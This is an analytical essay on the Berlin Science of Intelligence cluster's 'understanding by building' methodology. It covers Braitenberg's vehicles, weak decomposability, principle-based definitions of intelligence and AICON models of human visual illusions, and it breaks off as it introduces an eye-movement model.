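# Understanding intelligence by building it: the synthetic methodology of Berlin's Science of Intelligence cluster

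## The Berlin cluster and the older idea of building in order to understand

Science of Intelligence, or SCIoI, is a research cluster in Berlin where psychologists, biologists and philosophers work with roboticists and computer scientists to find the principles shared by all forms of intelligence, whether in people, animals, robots or computer programs. Technische Universität Berlin and Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin run the cluster, and their partners include Freie Universität Berlin, the University of Potsdam, the Charité university hospital and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public research funder, pays for it through Clusters of Excellence, a programme of large grants. According to Berlin University Alliance's *SCIoI*, the award came in 2018 and covered an initial seven years. The DFG's own record, *EXC 2002*, dates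 the work from 2019. SCIoI reports that the grant runs until the end of 2027 and that the DFG decided in 2025 not to extend it.

In SCIoI's *Cluster Report 2024* (2024), the cluster's spokesperson, the roboticist Oliver Brock, counts more than 130 researchers from twelve disciplines. These are psychology, behavioural biology, robotics, computer vision, machine learning, computational neuroscience, cognitive science, computer science and control engineering, as well as philosophy, sociology and educational science. SCIoI's homepage lists 145 researchers, 52 projects, 470 publications and 220 robots.

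The cluster sorts these fields into two kinds. Analytic disciplines study existing intelligent beings through observation, experiment and argument. For example, a behavioural biologist might film a school of fish and use their tracks to work out how each fish responds to its neighbours. Synthetic disciplines construct systems that behave intelligently, such as a robot fish that swims in that school. Jens Krause, a fish biologist in the cluster, recalls in the 2024 report that his group had many ideas about how schools work, but could test some of them only once engineers had built Robofish, a robot that can join a school of live fish. The robot lets experimenters decide what one member of the school will do next, which they can't do with live fish alone. Among other things, the group found that fish anticipate each other's behaviour.

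SCIoI's *Research Units* openly describes the existence of shared principles as a starting assumption. One of the cluster's four research units examines this assumption and the assumption that combining analytic and synthetic fields is a suitable way to study such principles. Either could be wrong without the other being wrong. If fish, people and robots turned out to have little in common, a robot fish would still be a good way to learn about fish.

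### The rule of 2018

The cluster's founding rule, as stated in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's 2018 announcement, *Science of Intelligence*, is that researchers must build everything they learn, including their methods, concepts and theories, into "technological artifacts", which can be robots or computer programs. The project summary for the first funding phase, in Exzellenzstrategie's *Science of Intelligence* on the funding programme's website, sets a stricter rule that every finding, method, concept or theory must "demonstrate its merits" by helping an artifact behave intelligently.

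These are different demands. Suppose a programmer codes a psychologist's theory of memory into a robot, but the robot does no better with it than without it. The theory meets the announcement's demand but not the summary's. The cluster later loosened the rule in another way. SCIoI's *Research Program*, its application for a second phase, counts mathematical formalisms as artifacts alongside robots and simulations. A set of equations doesn't behave in any ordinary sense, so this change makes the rule easier to meet for the fields least used to building things.

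The rule gives artifacts three jobs, and it helps to keep them apart.

One use of artifacts is to help researchers from different fields understand each other, since they often use the same word for different things. "Attention" can mean a pattern in people's reaction times to a psychologist and a particular operation inside a neural network to a machine learning engineer, and the two may not notice the difference for some time. A running program leaves less room for this confusion, because someone has had to give every quantity a value and put every step in an order. This is what the founders meant by calling artifacts a common "language". Brock hoped, as Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin quotes him, that knowledge consistent across several disciplines would point to the principles of intelligence, while contradictions would lead to new questions. But to make a vague theory run, the programmer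 must fill in whatever the theory left open, and a colleague from another field may not be able to tell which parts came from the theory and which the programmer added.

Artifacts also serve as tests of explanations. One of the cluster's best-known tasks is the lockbox, a kind of safe that cockatoos and robots have to open by observation and trial and error. If an account of how cockatoos open it skips a step, a robot built on that account should get stuck there, while a reader might never notice the gap. If the robot succeeds, that shows only that its mechanism is enough to open the box, since the bird may do it another way. The cluster gave this problem to sociologists. In SCIoI's project *Methodology of the synthetic approach* (2019–2025), Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer and colleagues asked under which conditions and for which purposes researchers may treat an artifact as the functional equivalent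 of a living agent.

The remaining job is technology. Engineers can more easily use an insight about intelligence if it is already built into a working machine. The first-phase summary lists several aims, including, "perhaps most importantly," the ability to construct intelligent artifacts for applications that matter to society.

A single artifact can do one of these jobs and none of the others. A robot hand might sell well even if biologists learn nothing about hands from it, and biologists might settle an argument using a simulation of a fish school that has no commercial use. So a robot that wins an engineering contest is evidence for the technological part of the claim, but the scientific part needs a different sort of evidence.

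### Moravec's paradox

The rule doesn't specify which kinds of intelligence to build. On this question, the cluster was guided by an observation that AI researchers including Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made in the 1980s. Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, seems paradoxical because people tend to judge how hard a task is by how hard it feels. They notice the effort of playing checkers more than that of crossing a room without walking into a table.

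The usual explanation is that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while people have played board games for only a few thousand, so complicated machinery for seeing and moving has had far more time to evolve. SCIoI generalizes from this and expects that the longer a skill took to evolve, the harder it will be to understand and reproduce. Moravec still held to the observation a decade later. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010) quotes a 1999 passage in which he noted that computer power had grown more than a millionfold in fifty years and that robots were "still put to shame by the behavioral competence of infants or small animals".

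The cluster drew two conclusions. The modest one is that intelligence research should emphasise sensorimotor skills, meaning the coupling of sensing and movement, and the bodies that carry them out, on the grounds that the difficulty lies there. The bolder one is that intelligence must include these skills, because in the history of animals everything else came later and rests on them. SCIoI presents this as a postulate, which seems right, since it doesn't follow from the history. Human reasoning may have grown out of seeing and grasping, but that doesn't mean every possible reasoner must develop the same way, and the checkers program in Moravec's own comparison has no body. The cluster can answer that its first proposal defined intelligent behaviour as adaptable, general, cost-effective, goal-directed and capable of being performed in the real world, and a checkers program is nowhere near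 general. But then the bolder conclusion depends in good part on the definition, when the evolutionary argument was supposed to support it.

The paradox led the cluster to study everyday behaviour. In SCIoI's *Current DFG Cluster funding concludes* (2025), the cluster's communications team calls the paradox its "compass" and names grasping, navigating, interacting and adapting as the behaviours it turned to. The team also writes that a toddler crosses a living room more robustly than a billion-dollar robot, a vivid comparison that no measurement supports. SCIoI's *Research Strategy* gives similarly ordinary examples: assembling a shelf without a manual, hiding an object from another person, and a swarm of fish escaping a predator. Assembling a shelf involves finding the right screw, holding two boards at an angle, and changing the plan when something wobbles, and it is not obvious where the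 seeing stops and the planning starts. The cluster preferred to study whole behaviours of this kind rather than separate components such as vision or memory. It later defended this choice by arguing that intelligent systems are weakly decomposable, meaning that their parts and the interactions between the parts are both complex.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

The idea of building something to understand it is much older than the Berlin cluster. Dawson and colleagues, who teach it with LEGO robots, connect it to Giambattista Vico, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that people truly know only what they have made. They also rebuild W. Grey Walter's "tortoise", a small wheeled robot from the mid-twentieth century that steered towards some lights and away from others. The best-known statement of the idea is *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984), a book of thought experiments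 by the Italian neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. It describes fourteen types of imaginary machine, each more complicated than the last. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, calls Braitenberg's work an important milestone in the study of intelligent behaviour.

The second vehicle is enough to show the method. It is a small cart with a light sensor at each front corner and a motor driving each rear wheel. More light on a sensor makes the connected motor run faster. The cart contains nothing else, so it has no memory, map or goal. The only design choice is whether each sensor's wire runs to the motor on its own side or crosses to the other.

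Put a lamp ahead of the cart and a little to the left. The left sensor is closer to the lamp and gets more light, say 10 units against 8 on the right. Suppose each unit of light adds one centimetre per second to the speed of a wheel, and the wheels are 10 centimetres apart. A cart with two driven wheels turns at a rate equal to the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels:

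turning rate = (10 − 8) / 10 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second.

Both wirings give this number, and they differ only in its direction. With straight wires the left wheel is the faster one, so the cart swings right, away from the lamp. As it leaves, both sensors get less light and it slows down, which means that it spends most of its time in dark places. With crossed wires the right wheel is faster and the cart swings left, towards the lamp. Now the light grows stronger, both motors speed up and the cart hits the lamp at high speed. (If the lamp is exactly straight ahead, the two readings are equal and either cart drives into it.)

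Braitenberg asks the reader to watch the two carts as if they were animals. In passages reproduced in University of Sussex lecture notes, he calls the first a coward and the second aggressive. He then reverses the effect of the sensors, so that light slows the motors, and creates two more characters with the same parts.

| Vehicle | Wires | Effect of light on motor | What it does near a lamp | Braitenberg's word for it |
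|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | straight | speeds it up | turns away | coward |
| 2b | crossed | speeds it up | turns towards it and accelerates | aggressive |
| 3a | straight | slows it down | turns towards it and stops, facing it | love |
| 3b | crossed | slows it down | slows nearby, then faces away | explorer |

Braitenberg warns in advance that the psychological words are misleading: "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". Someone who saw only the carts' behaviour would be tempted to credit them with fears and likings, but their builder knows that two wires produce it. Braitenberg made this into a law, stated in notes from Sarah Lawrence College as "uphill analysis and downhill invention". The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a review of the book that designing a mechanism from scratch is easier than working out from the behaviour what the mechanism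 is.

The table also shows how a built model can mislead when used as a test. Vehicles 2b and 3a both turn towards the lamp, but with opposite wiring. A biologist who had recorded only which way an insect turns could build either machine, watch it succeed and draw the wrong conclusion about the insect. Comparing the two designs suggests measuring speed next, because 2b accelerates as it approaches the lamp, while 3a slows gently to a stop. Barbara Webb, a biologist and roboticist, later took up this use of robots as models of particular animals.

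There is little need to build vehicle 2, because a few lines of arithmetic will predict what it does. In vehicle 4, Braitenberg lets the motor speed rise with the light up to a maximum and then fall again. Such a cart might approach a lamp, turn away when the light gets too strong, circle back, and repeat this indefinitely. According to the Sussex notes, you have to run a vehicle with connections of this kind to find out what it will do. Running one also reveals problems that nobody designed in, such as getting stuck in corners, for which these carts are notorious.

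### From a method to an obligation

Braitenberg showed the method at work, and Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier set it out as a research programme called "synthetic methodology" in their textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999). Its slogan is "understanding by building". *The Shanghai Lectures 2022* (Bonsignorio, 2022), a lecture course in the same tradition, describes the procedure as picking a behaviour of interest, modelling it in a robot or other artifact, and abstracting general principles from what happens. The robot is a tool for scientific investigation, and the models should be abstractions, "NOT copy of nature". Bonsignorio also asks how a given behaviour comes about, which he finds a more productive question than the old one of how to define intelligence.

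Bonsignorio already uses nearly all of SCIoI's vocabulary. He classes psychology, biology and neuroscience as analytic, and artificial intelligence and engineering as synthetic. He gives artificial intelligence three goals, which are understanding biological systems, developing theory and producing applications. These goals cover the testing of theories and the route to technology in the Berlin rule of 2018, but not translation between disciplines, which suggests the cluster added it. An institution with twelve disciplines needs a common language much more than a single laboratory that builds robots to understand insects.

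The strategy, which the 2018 announcement calls "a new approach in intelligence research", is new mainly in who has to follow it. Braitenberg needed only paper, and Pfeifer and Scheier recommended a method that readers were free to ignore. The Berlin rule applies to everyone in a large institution, including philosophers and educational researchers who would never otherwise have built anything. In its application for renewal, SCIoI uses this to distinguish itself from its peers. It describes the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT as a network without a shared research strategy, and says that Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lacks the synthetic approach. An applicant for funds has good reason to emphasise such contrasts, but the difference in organisation looks real.

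It is harder to tell whether the obligation achieved its purpose. SCIoI's *Preliminary and previous work* reports 339 publications up to August 2024, of which 81% connect two or more disciplines. The cluster contrasts this high share with cognitive science, which also set out to unite several fields but ended up mostly as psychology. But SCIoI also moved its researchers onto two floors of one building, with shared laboratories and a joint graduate programme, and people who work near each other tend to write papers together even when they aren't building a robot together.

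## The argument that intelligence must be built to be understood

SCIoI also defends its rule in a way that doesn't depend on how well its members work together. In its application for renewal, SCIoI argues that intelligence itself has features that make building the right way to study it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligent systems are weakly decomposable, so nobody can understand them by studying their parts one at a time.
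2. A mechanism is simpler to describe than all the behaviour it can produce, so researchers should look for mechanisms.
3. Researchers can inspect a working model of a mechanism, compare it with other models and run it in new situations, so it can carry findings from one field to another.

Therefore, researchers should turn what they learn about intelligence into working models.

### Parts and interactions

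The language of decomposing systems comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who graded complex systems by how easily they can be separated into independent parts. *Complex systems* (2011) explains that a system is decomposable if its behaviour is just the sum of what its parts do independently. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts affect each other, but only slightly compared with the workings of the whole. Over a short time each part behaves almost independently, and over a long time it depends on the others only in aggregate. In a well-insulated house, for example, the temperature of a bedroom over ten minutes depends on its own radiator. Over a day it also depends on the other rooms, but mostly through how warm the house is overall. SCIoI considers almost all engineered systems nearly decomposable.

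In a weakly decomposable system, the interactions are as much of a problem as the parts. Suppose a system has two parts with settings a and b, and its output is

output = 3a + 2b + k × a × b.

If both parts are set to 2, someone who tests each with the other switched off will measure 6 and 4, and will predict 10 for the two together. If k is 0.1, the true output is 10.4 and the prediction is close enough. If k is 5, the true output is 30, and two thirds of it comes from the interaction between the parts, which neither test could reveal.

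SCIoI took this view of intelligence from Andreas Schierwagen, a computer scientist at Leipzig. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2012) argues that brain research wrongly assumes near decomposability. Researchers split an ability into smaller abilities, look for the piece of brain that performs each one, and expect the pieces together to account for the whole. But a function often involves many brain areas, and an area often serves several functions. Schierwagen concludes that complex, integrated systems are "basically non-decomposable", and that taking them apart destroys what made them complex. SCIoI prefers "weakly decomposable", on the grounds that a truly non-decomposable system would have no structure at all. It presents this as a change of label, but the new term makes a much weaker claim, that such systems can be taken apart but can't be adequately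 understood that way.

SCIoI needs the weaker claim because Schierwagen's argument also counts against builders. He describes reverse engineering as analysis followed by synthesis. If the whole isn't a product of separable parts, assembling parts won't reproduce it, and he says that both steps "must necessarily fail". SCIoI quotes him on analysis but not on synthesis. His targets were large brain simulations such as the Blue Brain Project, which aimed to assemble a cortex from copies of a standard circuit, but the same objection seems to apply to a roboticist who connects a vision module to a planning module.

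In *Intelligence as Computation*, Brock (2024) gives the cluster's response, which is to develop components jointly, so that each can adjust to what the others are doing, instead of assembling finished modules. Programmers ordinarily do the opposite, fixing in advance what components may exchange and keeping it as simple as possible. SCIoI reports that strongly modular systems generalize poorly. Joint development is a decent answer to Schierwagen, since a builder who starts with interacting components doesn't have to recover them by taking a finished system apart. But it doesn't answer the strong form of his argument. He follows the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that no computable model, or combination of partial models, fully describes a truly complex system. If Rosen is right, a simulation of the mind will fail however its builders design it. Brock holds that intelligence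 is computation, so SCIoI can keep Schierwagen's criticism of analysis only by rejecting the theory he derives it from.

Another objection is that strong interactions may not rule out analysis. *Getting over Atomism*, a paper in the philosophy of science, disputes the claim that a system can't be decomposed if its parts depend on context and on each other, using a case from neuroscience in which one signal serves several functions. The equation above also illustrates this, since an experimenter who measures the two parts together as well as separately can work out k.

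Interactions between parts multiply the number of experiments needed. A system of 20 parts that can each be on or off has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Nobody could test a cockatoo in all of them, but a simulation that takes a tenth of a second per run could get through them in about 29 hours. This seems to me a better reason to build than the claim that analysis destroys what it studies.

SCIoI makes a similar point when it lists the advantages of artificial agents: researchers can read their internal states, repeat a trial exactly and disable parts at will.

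The evidence that living things are weakly decomposable is suggestive but mixed. In one of Brock's examples, experimenters attached an eye to a tadpole's tail. The tissue grew a connection from the eye to the nervous system, and the tadpole began to respond to light through the eye. Brock takes this to show that living components can interact in ways they did not evolve to. But an eye that still works on a tail is also a highly self-contained component, which counts against weak decomposability.

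SCIoI concludes from weak decomposability that a reductionist approach to intelligence "cannot succeed". It later says it will continue to work from the bottom up, by studying narrow phenomena under controlled conditions. These positions are consistent only if the conclusion means that bottom-up work is not enough by itself. SCIoI's complaint is that researchers explain narrow phenomena without connecting the explanations. It wants to add top-down work on complex behaviour in realistic settings, and "middle-out" work that starts from a suspected principle and proceeds in both directions.

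This is close to what Simon thought. He wrote in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) proposes a similar compromise, in which researchers first build models that solve the real problems of natural cognition and then try to understand the solutions reductively.

SCIoI also often quotes Simon's remark that "complexity, correctly viewed, is only a mask for simplicity". Simon's reason for this optimism was near decomposability, which, according to *Simon on complexity* (2013), he counted as a major factor in people's ability to understand complex systems at all. SCIoI denies that intelligence has this property, so it has to find the simplicity elsewhere.

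### Describing the agent instead of its behaviour

The cluster looks for simplicity in the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Behaviour depends on both the agent and its surroundings, and a small change in either can change what happens. For example, a robot that picks up cups might work in surroundings that vary in ten ways, such as the light, the height of the table and the weight of the cup. If each factor has three possible values, the robot can face 3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations, and a full list of its behaviour needs an entry for each. An eleventh factor would triple the list to 177,147 entries, but the robot's control program would stay the same length.

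The comparison flatters the mechanism, because nobody has to describe behaviour by listing it. Brock suggests measuring complexity in something like Kolmogorov's way, by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A fairly short program could print the whole list of 59,049 entries. It would contain the robot's control program, a simulation of the room and an instruction to go through the situations in turn. So, roughly,

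complexity of behaviour ≤ complexity of agent + complexity of surroundings + a constant.

By this measure, describing only the agent saves at most what it would take to describe its surroundings. That saving could still be large, since real kitchens vary in far more than ten ways, but it is far smaller than a factor of 59,049.

A behaviour is sometimes simpler than the mechanism that produces it. "She stops at red lights" describes a driver's behaviour in five words, while the mechanism includes two eyes, a leg and billions of neurons. SCIoI would answer that neurons are the wrong level at which to describe the driver. It calls a model mechanistic if the model captures the regularity that the agent exploits to produce the behaviour, and for the driver this might be a simple link between a colour and a pedal. The argument then depends on choosing the right level of abstraction, which SCIoI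 itself calls the "key challenge". The premise is then that every kind of intelligent behaviour has a mechanism that is simple at some level, which remains unproven. Two wires produce every path that Braitenberg's carts take, but nobody yet knows whether a cockatoo's behaviour has a similarly simple mechanism.

A mechanism can also be easy to describe but very hard to find, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as two of Braitenberg's carts do when they turn towards the lamp. SCIoI calls this the many-to-one mapping problem, says it faces the problem every day, and tries to address it by accumulating evidence over many studies. If there were 1,000 candidate mechanisms and each experiment eliminated half of those remaining, ten experiments would leave about one. However, there is no fixed list of candidates, and SCIoI accepts that a sufficiently complex model can fit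 any behaviour.

A better reply is that researchers don't always need to find the one true model. If every model that fits the experimental results shares some feature, they can draw conclusions about that feature and leave the rest open.

### What a working model adds

Suppose a psychologist plots how long a cockatoo takes to open a lockbox on each successive attempt and fits a curve. The curve is a descriptive model. Even if it fits well, it doesn't predict what the bird will do if someone swaps two of the bolts. A program that tries each bolt and remembers which ones moved is a mechanistic model, and the psychologist can run it on the altered box. A biologist can read the same program and object to a particular line. SCIoI says that comparing its models in this way revealed recurring patterns of information processing, which became its eight candidate principles of intelligence.

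But building something is not enough to understand it, by the cluster's own account. SCIoI writes that AI systems have become so complex that they are nearly impossible to understand fully with current methods. Yet engineers built these systems and can read every number inside them. HU Berlin's *EXC 2002/2*, a description of the cluster's work from 2026, adds that AI has so far contributed little to the understanding of intelligence. SCIoI can reply that it asks for an artifact in which someone has deliberately encoded a finding, whereas engineers train a large neural network without writing its mechanism down. This distinction is fair, but it means that understanding comes from knowing why each part is there, and only partly from getting the artifact to work.

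Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that scientists can understand cognition as computation without having to recreate it. They call the opposing view "makeism". In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij divide makeism into three claims: that people can remake cognition in computers, that remaking it would explain it, and that explaining it requires remaking it. Their examples include the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who wrote that the only way to make sure we understand a mechanism is "to replicate the mechanism in a different medium". SCIoI's rule that all insights must become artifacts comes close to the third claim.

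Astronomers explained the orbits of the planets without building any planets, which is an obvious counterexample to the idea that understanding requires building. SCIoI can easily reply that it accepts mathematical formalisms as artifacts, so Newton's equations would qualify. But if equations are enough, "intelligence must be built to be understood" means little more than "a theory of intelligence must be precise". That removes most of the disagreement with van Rooij and colleagues, who also want explicit, formal theories and recommend mathematical analysis as a way to get them. The three premises do support an intermediate claim, that running a model is often the only practical way to discover what a theory of many interacting parts predicts.

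### From intelligent behaviour to principles

The interest in mechanisms led SCIoI to change its definition of intelligence. Its first proposal defined intelligence by qualities of behaviour, such as being adaptable and goal-directed. This is the usual approach. AI researchers have traditionally cared much more about what a machine does than how it does it, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that existing definitions rarely cover the mechanisms by which intelligence leads to intelligent behaviour.

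Under SCIoI's later definition, an agent is intelligent in a particular ecological niche, meaning the tasks and surroundings it has to cope with, if it produces its behaviour by using the principles relevant to that niche. HU Berlin summarises the change as a move to principles of "how intelligence is built, rather than how intelligence behaves". SCIoI requires a principle to have four properties:

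- **Generality.** It applies to intelligent behaviour across different tasks, environments, species and levels of abstraction.
- **Mechanistic behaviour generation.** It describes the process that produces the behaviour.
- **Regularity.** It captures a dependable relationship between the agent's body, its environment and what happens when they interact, and so reduces the number of possibilities the agent must deal with.
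- **Constructiveness.** It gives designers a guideline for building intelligent agents.

One SCIoI example of regularity, the least obvious of these, is a person who ties a rope to a pole to draw a circle in the sand. A free hand can go anywhere on the ground, so its position has two coordinates, x and y. With the pole at the origin and a taut rope of length r, the hand's position must satisfy x² + y² = r². This leaves only the angle to control, so the person no longer has to know how to draw a circle. As for constructiveness, SCIoI's *Candidate Principles of Intelligence* compares a principle to the idea of a gear. An engineer can use that idea to change the speed and direction of a rotation, but still has to choose the gear's size, material and number of teeth.

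The definition looks circular. Principles are regularities in how intelligent behaviour comes about, so researchers have to know which behaviour is intelligent before they can look for the principles. But whether an agent is intelligent depends on whether it uses those principles. Two people who disagreed about whether a school of fish is intelligent might not be able to settle the question with this definition.

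SCIoI avoids this problem by adding a test. An agent is intelligent only if it can generalize, which means that it still succeeds when its surroundings vary substantially in ways that matter to the task. Experimenters can check this without knowing any principles, for example by giving a cockatoo a lockbox with its bolts in a new order. However, the test brings behaviour back into a definition that was meant to replace it. The principles become part of a hypothesis that agents generalize because they use them. This is arguably an improvement, since a hypothesis, unlike a definition, can turn out to be false.

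To test the claim, though, researchers must be able to tell when a system uses a principle. SCIoI says that systems that satisfy none of the principles, such as cars, calculators, surveillance cameras and thermostats, are not intelligent. Yet one of its candidate principles is the combination of different kinds of computation, such as digital and mechanical, and a modern car has both a digital engine controller and a suspension that adjusts mechanically to the road. SCIoI could say that the car doesn't combine them in the right way, but it would have to explain what the right way is without mentioning intelligence.

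SCIoI says that an intelligent system needn't have all of the principles, and Brock told SCIoI that combining them all wouldn't automatically produce something intelligent. He also acknowledges that researchers may never find a sharply defined set.

One possible defence of the project is an analogy with temperature. People first told hot from cold by touch, then built thermometers that agreed with touch in the clear cases, and eventually trusted the thermometer when the two disagreed. SCIoI could likewise begin with agents that everyone considers intelligent, work out the principles that produce their behaviour, and use those principles to judge doubtful cases. This would work only if the principles could predict, before any tests, which new agents will generalize.

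### Does an artifact need a body?

The cluster emphasizes sensing and movement, but its artifacts need not have bodies. It accepts simulations and equations, and it includes large language models among the "artificial species" it studies. Its members also disagree about vocabulary. HU Berlin's description criticizes today's AIs as "disembodied", whereas Brock had argued two years earlier that nothing can be disembodied. He reasoned that a computer chip is a physical arrangement of materials just as a hand is, and that the brain is part of the body, so he finds the word "embodied" unhelpful in intelligence research.

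Brock proposes instead that brains and bodies both compute, but in different ways. A digital computer switches tiny circuits on and off, while an analog one uses continuously varying currents and voltages. Nervous systems perform neural computation, and bodies perform mechanical computation, as when a springy foot lands on uneven ground and settles into a good position without the brain working out the angle. A very stiff robot with strong motors and fast digital control also has a body, but its program determines everything it does, at least until it touches something that gives way. Brock's terms distinguish this robot from the springy foot, whereas "embodied" applies to both.

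Brock starts from pancomputationalism, the view that every physical process is a computation. On this view a rock computes just as a foot does, and critics object that the word "computation" then loses its meaning. Brock answers by counting only the processes that contribute to the behaviour of the agent in question. This excludes gas clouds in a distant galaxy, for example, but it excludes little that is close to the agent, since gravity, friction and the circulation of the blood all contribute to walking.

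The dispute is clearest in the case of the centrifugal governor, which uses spinning weights to regulate an engine's speed. Vincent Müller and Matej Hoffmann deny that it is a computer, even though a computer could replace it. Brock finds it implausible that the same function should count as computation in one device and not in the other. Either position is compatible with his practical advice to ask which part of a task the controller does and which part the materials do.

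According to Brock, different kinds of computation can probably all solve the same problems in principle, but differ in how easily they solve them. If so, a simulation could do whatever a rubber foot does, and an artifact wouldn't strictly need a body. But the programmer would have to know which physics matters and write it in, while real rubber bends correctly even if nobody knows the equations. Brock also suspects that a problem gets easier when the same kind of computation is available in both the agent and the object, as when a soft finger presses against a cup and mechanics governs both. For a theory of grasping, that is a good reason to build a physical hand. A theory of how people combine what they see with their own eye movements may need only a program, as long as the program includes those movements.

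## How a built model tests a theory: two studies of human vision

SCIoI tests theories about living beings with what it calls the analytic-synthetic loop. Researchers start with something they have observed in people or animals and build it into an artifact. They experiment on the artifact until it yields an untested prediction, then test that prediction on people or animals and use the result to improve the artifact. SCIoI's motto for this, "understanding biology to build robots, and building robots to understand biology", comes from Barbara Webb's 2001 paper on robots as models of animals.

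Building an artifact helps researchers study intelligence because it is easier to inspect, reset and take apart than an animal. A cockatoo learns from its first attempt at a lockbox, so nobody can repeat that attempt with the same bird, and disabling part of the bird would require surgery. But an experiment on a program is evidence only about the program until someone checks whether the result also holds for the animal.

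The cluster has applied the loop to human vision in two main studies. One progressed to new experiments on people, while the other compared a model with recordings of eye movements and left new experiments for later.

### How AICON works

Both studies use AICON (Active InterCONnect), a modelling framework from Brock's robotics laboratory. *No Plan but Everything Under Control* (Mengers and Brock, 2025) describes its two building blocks. A recursive estimator repeatedly updates its estimate of one quantity, such as the distance to an object, from the previous estimate and any new information. An interconnection is an equation that links several quantities, so that knowing some of them narrows down the others.

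*Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities* (2026) gives an example that links a robot's own velocity, its distance from a target, and the shift of the target in its camera image. Suppose the robot moves sideways at 0.1 metres per second and a target straight ahead shifts across its view at 0.05 radians per second. The shift equals the sideways speed divided by the distance, so the target is 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 metres away. The robot could not have worked out this distance from a single picture. If the robot instead knows the distance well but its own speed poorly, it can use the same equation to correct its speed estimate.

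The interconnections are "active" because the information they pass on depends on the state of the whole system. For example, if the robot drives straight at the target, the target stays in the middle of the image at any distance, and the robot can't use the equation to estimate distance until it moves sideways again. *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that builders can add a new interconnection without changing the others, because each one involves only the estimators it links.

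AICON can also choose actions. The programmer writes the goal as a number to minimize, and the system calculates, along each path through the network, how much a small change in movement would reduce that number. It then follows the path that gives the largest reduction. If an interconnection is currently useless, one of the paths may lead through the quantity that would make it useful, and changing that quantity becomes a subgoal. The two vision models don't need this method, because the first only perceives and the second has its own way of choosing eye movements.

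According to Science of Intelligence's *Capabilities and consequences of recursive, hierarchical information processing in visual systems*, the team got the idea of using AICON for human vision when it noticed that diagrams of the robot algorithm looked strikingly like those of the human visual system. Both show many parts with strong connections between them, as the cluster's idea of weak decomposability would suggest. The resemblance is weak evidence that the two work alike, but it is a good enough reason to run an experiment.

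### Two illusions

The first illusion, which Cohen-Duwek and Spitzer (2018) describe in *Filling-in Model Predicts Afterimage Effects*, involves coloured afterimages. The viewer looks at a shape with two or more colours. An empty outline matching one of the coloured parts then replaces it, and the viewer sees the outline filled with the complement of that part's colour. A different outline produces a different colour, even though the eyes have adapted to the same picture.

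In the second illusion, called silencing by motion, a group of objects flickers steadily. When the objects start to move, the flicker seems to slow down or stop, although it continues as before.

The Berlin team built a small AICON model of each effect. In the afterimage model, estimates of colour and shape adjust each other. The silencing model does the same with motion and luminance (brightness). A moving object changes the light at every point it passes, so part of the signal could come from either movement or flicker, and the model has to divide that part between the two.

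Battaje, Hanning and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Human and Robot Perception*, a conference poster, report four experiments that tested the models' predictions.

| Observers | What the team tested | What the model predicted | What people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | outlines rotated or enlarged relative to the original shape | a weaker afterimage | weaker for some, mostly unchanged for others |
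| 12 | whether afterimages exist that nobody had reported | eight-pointed stars as well as the usual four-pointed one | mostly four-pointed stars, some eight-pointed ones in several colours, fewer in a single colour |
| 22 | objects moving randomly instead of rotating together | stronger silencing at low speeds | stronger at low speeds, but the effect dropped at higher speeds |
| 23 | both kinds of motion at once | weaker silencing for some combinations | weaker for some observers, stronger for others |

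The experiment with 12 observers is the most impressive because the model predicted something that people could see but nobody had described. Only a minority saw it, though, and it would help to know how often people report eight-pointed stars when the model predicts none. The prediction about random motion is also a success, since the team had set the model up to mimic silencing by orderly motion. The poster marks this prediction "(mostly) true!". SCIoI's application for renewal leaves out the "mostly" and reports that experiments showed the illusion predictions were correct.

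The results with 20 and 23 observers are harder to judge because people differed so much. In a later conference talk, *Studying Visual Illusions Through Robotic Perceptual Models*, Battaje, Godinez and colleagues trace such differences to basic model settings, such as time constants. A time constant describes how quickly an estimate responds to a change. After a sudden change in brightness, an estimator with a time constant of 0.1 seconds covers 63% of the change in the first 0.1 seconds, while one with a time constant of 0.2 seconds covers 39%. Silencing models with different time constants produce different trends, and the team found people who matched each.

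This is a neat explanation, but it makes the model hard to refute. If one setting gives weaker silencing and another gives stronger silencing, the model can fit an observer who shows either. A stricter test would measure each person's time constants in a task with one kind of motion, then predict whether that person's silencing will be weaker or stronger when both kinds are present. Coin tosses would get all 23 observers right only about once in 8 million tries, so even a moderately good score would be some evidence for the model.

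In the abstract of its 2024 preprint, which Science of Intelligence reproduces, the team also reports resolving inconsistencies between predictions and results "through iterative model adjustments". The loop is supposed to work this way, but a result that prompted an adjustment can't also confirm the adjusted model.

Early results from a follow-up in virtual reality suggest that people see one of the illusions more strongly when the object is farther away and when they interact with it. Neither model estimates distance or the viewer's actions, so the next version may need a larger change that adds both.

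### Where people look in a video

People look around by making quick jumps of the eyes, called saccades. Between jumps, the gaze rests on something or follows it as it moves. *A robotics-inspired scanpath model reveals the importance of uncertainty* (Mengers, Roth and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that takes a video and produces a sequence of gaze positions. The program has to find the objects in the scene and choose where to look next, and these two problems depend on each other. The objects people perceive guide their eyes, but people perceive an object's edges more precisely once they look at it.

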